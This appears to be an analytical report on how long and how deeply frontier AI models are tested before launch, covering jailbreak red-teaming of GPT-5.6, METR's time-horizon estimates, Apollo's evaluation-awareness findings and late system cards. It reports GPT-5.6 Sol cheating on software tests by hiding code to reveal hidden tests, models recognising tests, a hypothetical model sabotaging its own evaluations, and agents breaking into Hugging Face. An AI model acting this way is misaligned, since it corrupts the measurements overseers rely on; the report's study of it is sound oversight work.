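The government was worried about the new models' ability to find and exploit security flaws. According to Fortune (2026), this was the second time in a month that government concerns had held back a leading company's best model. In early June, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its top models. A new executive order on AI and cybersecurity also asks companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary government review 30 days before public release,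 according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

The GPT-5.6 preview gave testers 13 more days before the public launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that four private red-teaming organisations had access from June 3, which was 23 days before the first customers got the model and 36 days before the public launch. OpenAI used their findings to strengthen the safeguards throughout, and says it dealt with all of them before launch.

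UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards over several rounds, reporting jailbreaks and testing again after the fixes. In every round it found a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks it received. The extra time made the safeguards stronger, but UK AISI expected that more testing would turn up similar jailbreaks.

SecureBio also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards after the limited release on June 26. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99% of the safe questions but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. If the June 26 release had been general, the public would already have had the model when SecureBio ran this test.

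More testing took place once the launch date moved, which is some evidence that the date had been limiting it. But most of the extra work was of a kind already under way. Thirteen days are too few for an uplift trial, so the delay gives little evidence about whether a company with months to spare would run one. OpenAI objected that the delay kept the model from users and from people who defend computer systems, and argued that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

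OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company held back parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it built and tested stronger safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework required these safeguards because Astra was the company's first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

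Part of the delay followed a security incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. By September, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations.

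A company can therefore postpone a flagship when its rules or the government give it a clear reason. Both delays concerned cyberattacks, an area where testers could demonstrate specific dangerous abilities. A delay may be harder to justify for a slow study that has not yet found anything.

### What evaluators lack besides time

Charnock and colleagues argue that external evaluators need more time, deeper access to the model, and more information about it. A longer testing window doesn't make up for a lack of access or information.

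Evaluators usually have what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, which lets them send requests to the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's workings, such as the model's internal activity or the responses of its safety filters, and may let evaluators fine-tune the model. White-box access lets them see and change the model's internal states and design their own ways of training it. The paper cites research that used such methods to find dangerous abilities that testing through questions and answers had missed.

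Deeper access can save time as well. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly with probability p. An evaluator who sees only the answers has to ask n times, and the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model gives a particular answer with probability p = 0.5, estimating p from 100 attempts gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, and reducing that to 1 point takes 2,500 attempts. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each answer can read off p in a single run. This saves fewer runs when the model reasons at length before answering, because p then depends on which line of reasoning it happens to follow.

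Evaluators lack information such as what the model was trained on, how the company will deploy it, what the company's own tests found and how the safeguards work. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, an outsider who hasn't seen the instructions the company gave it may not know whether it lacked the knowledge or was holding back. Companies differ in how much they share about their own tests. A company might only confirm that an outsider's findings don't contradict its own, as OpenAI did for METR, or it could hand over full reports and transcripts, which would let the evaluator look for mistakes in the company's methods.

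Access improved in some respects with GPT-5.6. The private red teams and UK AISI could see how OpenAI's filters classified each request as they worked, and could read the reasoning of the model that made the final blocking decisions. Seeing the filter responses, which counts as grey-box access under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, let the testers look for weak points systematically instead of guessing. UK AISI could also read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning, but not that of the older models it used for comparison. More days of testing would not have provided the missing reasoning, and the institute advised caution about comparisons that relied on reasoning.

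Companies have reasons to restrict access. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and aspects of its design, and leaked details of the filters would help attackers. Someone at the company also has to set up and supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person. They propose matching the depth of access to how much the model has changed. A minor update might need only black-box access, while a large jump in capability would justify examining the model's internals.

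The length of the testing period also affects how useful other kinds of access are. An evaluator with a few days has no time to read long internal reports, so sharing them achieves little. During a longer test, the model may change so much that the results describe a different version from the one the company launches. METR's published observations on Mythos 5.2 could have this problem because they date from almost seven weeks before launch. Evaluators can have a long test of the final version only if the company finishes the model well before releasing it.

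Charnock and colleagues assume that an evaluator's staff stays constant, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. That assumption is reasonable for one model but less so for a year of launches. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together release about 14 top models a year at their 2026 pace. One team spending two weeks on each would need 28 weeks. It would need 56 weeks if it spent 20 business days on each, the appropriate length for most such tests under the EU's code of practice. Even if every company offered the longer window, evaluators would have to hire more people or skip some launches.

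## Which tests do not fit in the time available?

More staff would let evaluators cover more launches, but some tests would still take longer than the testing window. Two or three weeks with a model is usually enough to run automated tests whose tasks already exist. It is too short for a trial in which people learn laboratory work, and often too short to investigate unexpected behaviour.

### A test campaign, step by step

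METR's time-horizon test typically takes at least one to two weeks, though the automated runs of software tasks should take about a day per model, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The rest of the time goes to setting up, fixing problems and checking results.

METR can create the tasks before it has the model. It pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt most of them, and measures each task's difficulty by the average time of the successful attempts. In January 2026, it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). People can work on different tasks at once, but long tasks need a lot of labour. If 50 tasks take 32 hours each and two people attempt each one, the total is 3,200 hours, or four weeks for 20 people working full time.

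When a model arrives, METR's staff set up access and try it on a few practice tasks. They choose a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and adjust it when the model fails for trivial reasons. This process, called elicitation, is hard to speed up because each adjustment depends on the previous attempt. It can also change the result a great deal. In one Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the company's standard one.

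METR then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. More computers make this faster, but METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Afterwards, software and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review those runs before METR finalizes the scores.

| Step | Can it happen before access? | Do more people or computers shorten it? |
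|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks and timing people on them | Yes | Yes, though each attempt still takes as long as the task |
| Elicitation | No | Only partly, since each attempt builds on the last |
| Automated runs | No | Yes |
| Reading flagged transcripts | No | Yes |
| Designing tests for unexpected behaviour | No | Only partly |
| Human trials | Only the planning and recruitment | No |

Suppose a campaign involves s days of work that has to happen in order, and p person-days of work that staff can divide among themselves. A team of n people then needs

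s + p/n days.

Suppose a test requires five days of work that can't be divided among people (s = 5) and 20 person-days of work that can (p = 20). Four people need ten days and eight people need seven and a half, so doubling the team saves only a quarter of the time. No team can finish in less than five days.

Checking can also continue after the launch. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, then improved its system for detecting cheating and corrected one published score on February 17 and two more on March 6 as a result. None of the three changed by more than a quarter of a percentage point, so finishing late did little harm in this case. Outside reviewers cannot review a company's risk report until they have it. METR published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 five weeks after the model's launch.

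AI already does some of the reading and scoring, but designing new tests is harder to automate. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. For now, a problem that needs a new kind of test can't be tested for until people design one.

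### Why Apollo Research gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research had little time to test Opus 4.6. It received an early checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, less than two weeks before the launch. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment. But the model often wrote that it might be in a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. A model may behave better when it treats a situation as a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of alignment. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. In a statement it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo said that its testing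 should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

UK AISI tested the same model, Opus 4.6, for three working days and did report findings. It already had a set of simulated situations in which a model could sabotage AI safety research, along with results from two earlier models, so it could report a comparison. It found no sabotage. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, so the problem that stopped Apollo was less visible. When UK AISI asked directly, however, the model recognised a single interaction as a test 45.5% of the time. UK AISI warned that this awareness complicated its results too.

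Apollo's explanation is among the clearest evidence that lack of time can prevent a safety assessment. It's less clear how much time would have been enough, since a few more weeks might have allowed a useful experiment but not a reliable method of accounting for evaluation awareness. Anthropic tried one approach, repeating some behavioural tests while it suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. That requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack. Nine months later, cheema was still criticising the lack of estimates of how evaluation awareness affected Mythos 5.2.

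Anthropic's testers also worked "under time pressure", and used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such a role to influence the measurement of its capabilities. For instance, it could introduce a bug that lowers its score on a dangerous task. Anthropic also warned that staff on a compressed schedule may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

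Anthropic judged that this was not a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in the model. This argument is circular to the extent that it relies on tests the model helped to repair. However, Anthropic used an older model, Opus 4.5, to conduct and score its main behavioural audit, and it also had evidence from staff and customers who had used Opus 4.6.

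Going back to having people do all the checking would be slow. The audit included about 2,400 investigations per model. If a person needed 15 minutes to read each one, the reading alone would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. Several readers could share that work, but a company that wants the same coverage within a few weeks has a strong reason to use a model.

### A trial that outlasted its models

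Some human trials fit before a launch. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran an uplift trial in which experts produced virology protocols with the model's help. Testing whether novices can carry out the work a protocol describes takes much longer.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with biology tasks in a physical laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no hands-on experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and had their safety filters switched off. The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

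Participants worked alone on five tasks that represented the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

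Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

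The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because far fewer people succeeded than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. By a standard approximation, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may also need to be longer, to give people time to finish.

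Even eight weeks is close to the typical gap of about ten weeks between major releases at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The models also changed during the trial. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five, so most of the AI help came from older models.

Hong and colleagues published on February 18, 2026, 180 days after the last session. By then the three companies had released at least six newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the next day. The count would be higher if it included small models and specialised coding models.

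### How much can a model improve during the lag?

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If capability grew at that rate, a lag of m months would correspond to growth by a factor of

2^(m/3.6).

Hong and colleagues' trial was published 5.9 months after its last session and 7.8 months after its first. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow by a factor of about 4.2 in 7.5 months and about 3.1 in 5.9 months.

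The fourfold figure is only an illustration. It describes the length of software tasks, while the trial measured whether novices could handle cells and DNA, so a time horizon four times as long doesn't mean four times as many novices would succeed. More broadly, "four times as capable" has no fixed meaning if, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, AI capability has no scale on which one step always represents the same improvement.

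Even within software, equal multiples of a time horizon can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

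The growth rate of time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so the horizons would grow between about 3.7-fold and 5-fold over 7.5 months. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

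The estimated growth rate also depends on the period measured. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Cotra (2026) wrote that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that slower rate, 7.5 months would bring little more than one doubling. Benchmark performance can also differ from performance at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the companies' data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

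These objections cast doubt on the number but not on the concern about the lag. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models, noting that newer biology systems make fewer errors and that novices may get better at using AI.

### Why measurement is getting harder

To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve that can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

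Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people t hours, β is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is 50%. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than h to estimate it, including some so long that the model usually fails.

Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. This shortage of long tasks had already made the estimate for Opus 4.6 imprecise. Cotra gives it as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Opus 4.5 had managed about five hours two and a half months earlier, so Opus 4.6 was probably an improvement, but the test could not show by how much.

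Repeating the same tasks provides new information mainly about those that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A more precise estimate therefore requires more tasks, and more people to write and attempt them.

METR had new, harder tasks by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, so human performance is less useful as an upper limit for the test.

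Comparing models with people is now harder on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reported that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and they also fell short at designing useful evaluations. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but METR needed its own staff to judge the evaluation designs. As more of the interesting differences between models and people involve judgement, more of the testing depends on people whose time is limited.

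The results of a longer study with better access can also be uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was not tied to a launch, but METR still found that much of Anthropic's confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Time or method: the case of GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's three estimates of its time horizon were far apart, and each was uncertain.

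| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several long tasks that were especially informative.

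With more time, METR could have reduced some of this uncertainty. It thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so it could have rewritten the instructions, closed the loopholes and run the tasks again. Adding comparable tasks would also have narrowed the statistical interval. If the interval's width on a logarithmic scale is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, four times as many tasks would reduce the eightfold range under the standard rule to less than threefold.

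But the estimates under the most and least generous rules would still have differed by a factor of more than 20, so the method was the main limit during the testing window.

METR lacked a better method partly because it had not had enough time to develop one. It published its GPT-5.6 Sol result on June 26 and the results from its new tasks on November 20, nearly five months later. By then, OpenAI had replaced its flagship model twice. A delay of a few weeks would not have let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol with the new tasks unless it had started building them months earlier.

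METR still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. It did not need a precise time horizon because it judged the model to be well below the threshold. The same uncertainty would matter much more for a model close to the threshold.

### When do results carry over to the next model?

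The results of a slow test may remain useful after the tested model is no longer the flagship, because its successor usually has much in common with it. METR's use of the long-term trend points to this, and companies rely on it too. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 cites experience with earlier models as part of the case that the new one is safe.

UK AISI's results for three Claude models, reported in the Opus 4.6 system card, show how well this works over short periods. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 eight weeks later and Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after that.

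| UK AISI's measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised a single interaction as a test, when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Identified which of two conversations was a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Refused to help with safety research | 62% | 60% | 26% |

On three of the four measures, Opus 4.5 behaved much like Sonnet 4.5, but Opus 4.6 behaved very differently. The time between releases was similar, so the age of a result was a poor guide to whether it still applied.

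Evidence that a model can do something dangerous usually applies to later models better than evidence that it can't, because successors tend to be more capable. A company that finds a dangerous ability therefore has good reason to keep its safeguards for the next model. There are exceptions, such as Opus 4.6, which was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's expert trial but did better across a range of other biology tests. Different checkpoints of Opus 4.6 also had different strengths, and Anthropic used the highest score from any of them when it assessed dangerous capabilities.

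A negative result is harder to extend to better models. Hong and colleagues' trial puts an upper limit on how much AI models from mid-2025 are likely to have helped novices, but a better model could help them more. Researchers can still reuse the trial's tasks and scoring rules, and its internet-only group gives them an idea of how many people succeed without AI. For a clean comparison, they would need a new control group, because the next recruits might be more skilled.

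Running a quick test, such as UK AISI's, on both a model and its successor can help to decide whether the result of a slow study on the first still applies to the second. If the two behave almost identically on a test closely related to the slow study, it is reasonable to carry the result over.

That approach works less well for laboratory uplift. Hong and colleagues chose models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, but the models made no significant difference to how many novices finished the core tasks. A newer model's higher score on the same benchmarks would therefore be weak evidence that it helps novices more, and finding out would take another trial of eight weeks or longer.

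## Do safety reports appear when the models do?

Outsiders can use a company's test results only after the company publishes them. Most leading developers now publish a system card on the day they release a model. But in 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI each released a prominent system three to six weeks before publishing its card.

### Release dates and card dates

In the table below, a model's release date is the day the public or paying customers could first use it, even if the company called it a preview. The lag is the number of days from that date until the first system card came out. Deep Research is an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and Grok is a series of models from Elon Musk's company xAI.

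| System | Released | First system card | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | Feb 2, 2025 | Feb 25, 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 25, 2025 | Apr 16, 2025 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 14, 2025 | None | – |
| o3 | Apr 16, 2025 | Apr 16, 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 9, 2025 | Aug 20, 2025 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | Aug 7, 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | Sep 19, 2025 | Sep 19, 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 18, 2025 | Nov 18, 2025 | 0 |
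| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 24, 2025 | Nov 24, 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | Feb 5, 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 19, 2026 | Feb 19, 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | Aug 6, 2026 | Aug 6, 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Oct 13, 2026 | Oct 13, 2026 | 0 |

Nine of the thirteen systems had a card on the day of release. The other four came out between February and July 2025. The table includes the best-known failures by design, so it can't be used to estimate how often companies publish cards late.

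The card dates for Gemini 3 Pro and later Google models come from Google DeepMind's list, which shows when each card was last updated. A card whose date matches the model's release was on time, but one with a later date may also have been on time and been updated since. The list dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card June 27, 2025, for example, but Google published a first version in April.

Google's reporting lags shrank as it sped up its releases, the opposite of what we would expect if frequent launches made reports late. The cards for its small models also seem to have been on time, since those for the four Flash models of 2026 span the same 106 days as the launches that Shao counted.

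Delays in publishing safety reports do more harm when companies replace their models quickly. Grok 4's report came 42 days after the model. If a company replaced its flagship after ten weeks, a delay that long would leave the model without a report for 60% of its time as the flagship.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a system card. The publication Transformer noted that Google's announcement didn't mention safety, and called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory".

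At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports with safety evaluations and adversarial testing results for "all new significant model public releases" that were more powerful than the industry's current best. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it also promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about how it assessed their risks.

On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company still hadn't published the report a week later. The spokesperson didn't answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

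Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and noted that it lacked details of red-teaming. According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It also promised a more detailed technical report once the final version of the model was available to everyone.

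Google updated the card on May 9 to cover a newer version of the model. The technical report existed by June 26, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) referred readers to it, so the report came at most 93 days after the March release.

In August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that the signatories wanted Google to publish safety reports on a set timeline and to name each outside tester, with exact testing dates. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that UK AISI had been among the testers of Gemini 2.5. This answered the question Fortune had asked in April, but Google did not say when the institute had done its tests.

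### When does a preview count as a release?

Google and its critics disagreed partly about which release date to count from. The April model card came 22 days after the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro but 62 days before the model became generally available on June 17. The technical report was about three months late counting from the first public version, and at most nine days late counting from general availability.

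In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind said it would publish one technical report per model family, after the family became generally available. The May update changed the name of the March model from "Preview" to "Experimental". But these labels are a poor guide to how many people can use a model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available to American college students while it was still a preview.

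An earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, seems to have had no card because Google labelled it experimental. It was Google's top model for almost seven weeks in early 2025, but Google's list has no card for it. According to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only". Google did test it for dangerous capabilities, and used the results for comparison in its successor's card.

People can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product, but there is a reasonable case for treating previews differently, because the company may still be changing the model and a long report could be out of date by the final release. A short card at first access and a fuller one at general release would deal with both problems, and OpenAI planned its GPT-5.6 reports this way. The British lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, which would remove the advantage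 of calling the model a preview.

Whether a model gets a safety report can also depend on whether its developer calls it "frontier". OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks, but the company also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which did have a safety report. Kahn and Nolan noted that GPT-4o was below OpenAI's risk thresholds, and that without a report outsiders couldn't know whether GPT-4.1 was too.

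In autumn 2026, Google announced its two largest Gemini 4 models before opening them to everyone. It announced Argon on September 30 and made it generally available on October 13, the date of its model card. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's safety work on Argon two hours after the launch announcement, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

Google first released Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders on October 28. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Google planned a broad release after gathering their feedback and improving the guardrails. Eight days later, on November 5, Google's list had no card for Carbon. That list doesn't show whether Carbon had a card by its general release five days later, or whether Hydrogen and Neon had cards when they were released after that. Of the four models, only Argon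 has a confirmed same-day card.

### Were the tests late, or only the writing?

A safety report can be late because the company finished its tests on time but took weeks to write and approve the text, or because it launched the model before the tests were complete. In the first case, the delay keeps outsiders from checking the launch decision, and more report writers would help. In the second, the company made that decision with less evidence, and fixing the problem requires faster tests or a later launch.

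At least part of the delay for Deep Research was probably time spent writing the card. OpenAI gave Transformer some information about its safety testing before publishing the card, so it had already done some tests.

Bankston thought Google might not have finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro even by the time the model card came out, or might have a new policy of holding back results until a model reached all users. In April, a Google spokesperson said that pre-release testing had included "development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Google's model card lists these separately from its safety framework's tests for severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The spokesperson's statement therefore left open whether Google had finished the severe-risk tests before the launch.

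Google's framework allowed it to launch a model before running all of those tests on it. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. Suppose that A is the alert threshold, C is the critical level and g is the most that capability can grow between rounds. The assumption is safe if

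A + g < C.

Google relied on this reasoning for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. In testing, the March version of 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, so Google could no longer rely on that assumption in that area. Google repeated some of its cybersecurity tests on the May version, which solved 22 of 48 challenges, one more than the March version. It concluded that the May version was still below the critical level. For the other severe risks, it relied on the March version's results.

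This approach schedules tests by growth in capability instead of by launches, which suits a company that often releases small updates. Its weakness is that Google has to estimate g in advance. If models improve faster than expected, a model could pass the critical level before the next round of tests.

Publishing test dates would settle most of these arguments. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, shows when testers got access and which version they had. A few companies at least state the order of events. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI wrote that it had evaluated the model's safety-relevant behaviour before release.

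### What the law requires

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to publish transparency reports. Developers must publish the report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet the requirement with a system card that contains this information.

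The law counts a model as deployed when a developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. It doesn't use the labels that caused the disputes of 2025, so a public preview like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro would almost certainly count. A limited release like Carbon's is harder to classify, because the defenders were using the model for their own work while Google collected their feedback. Because the law uses a computing threshold, a company also can't avoid the duty by arguing, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1, that another of its models scores higher.

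| Rule | When it applies | Deadline for the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since Jan 1, 2026 | At or before deployment | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From Jan 1, 2027 | At or before deployment | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since Aug 2025, fines since Aug 2026 | When the model goes on the market, with up to 15 business days' grace | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

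New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law. The amended act has not yet taken effect.

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Those that sign the code's safety chapter send a model report to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office can accept a full report up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and provides an interim report. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published 16 business days after the model, would have missed that limit by one day. The public may see much less than the AI Office, because the code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

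California's attorney general enforces SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed its framework, not whether it had met the law's publication deadline.

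Legal deadlines probably help explain why cards came out on time in 2026, but they can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic was already publishing its cards on launch day, and Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro was also on time, six weeks before SB 53 took effect. Public criticism may have influenced Google as much as the coming law did.

### Punctual reports can still be thin

None of these laws sets a minimum testing period. A company can meet the deadline by summarising a short round of tests or reusing an earlier report. Publishing a report on time is evidence that the company has an organised publication process, but it doesn't show that the testers had enough time.

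Google reuses a lot of text between model cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's limitations, acceptable uses and evaluation approach. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers them to the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, dated 20 days earlier. A sentence about acceptable use in the 3.8 card names 3.7 Flash instead of 3.8, which looks like text left over from the older card.

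Reusing text is sensible when little has changed, and it leaves staff more time for testing. But a reader can't tell whether the company checked that an old statement still applied. UK AISI tested three Claude models and found that behaviour can change a great deal between releases about ten weeks apart.

A company that publishes a short card may have published more elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* explains that the cards summarise results given in full in separate safety reports. The company published one for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about ten pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks alone, more than the whole of the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also covers elicitation, outside testing and whether the model might deliberately underperform in tests.

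Even a detailed report can go out of date when a company changes a model without renaming it. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna, while its coding agent Codex kept the July versions. The system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes the versions by month. It adds to the July card without replacing it, so a reader has to know which product someone was using to tell which card applies.

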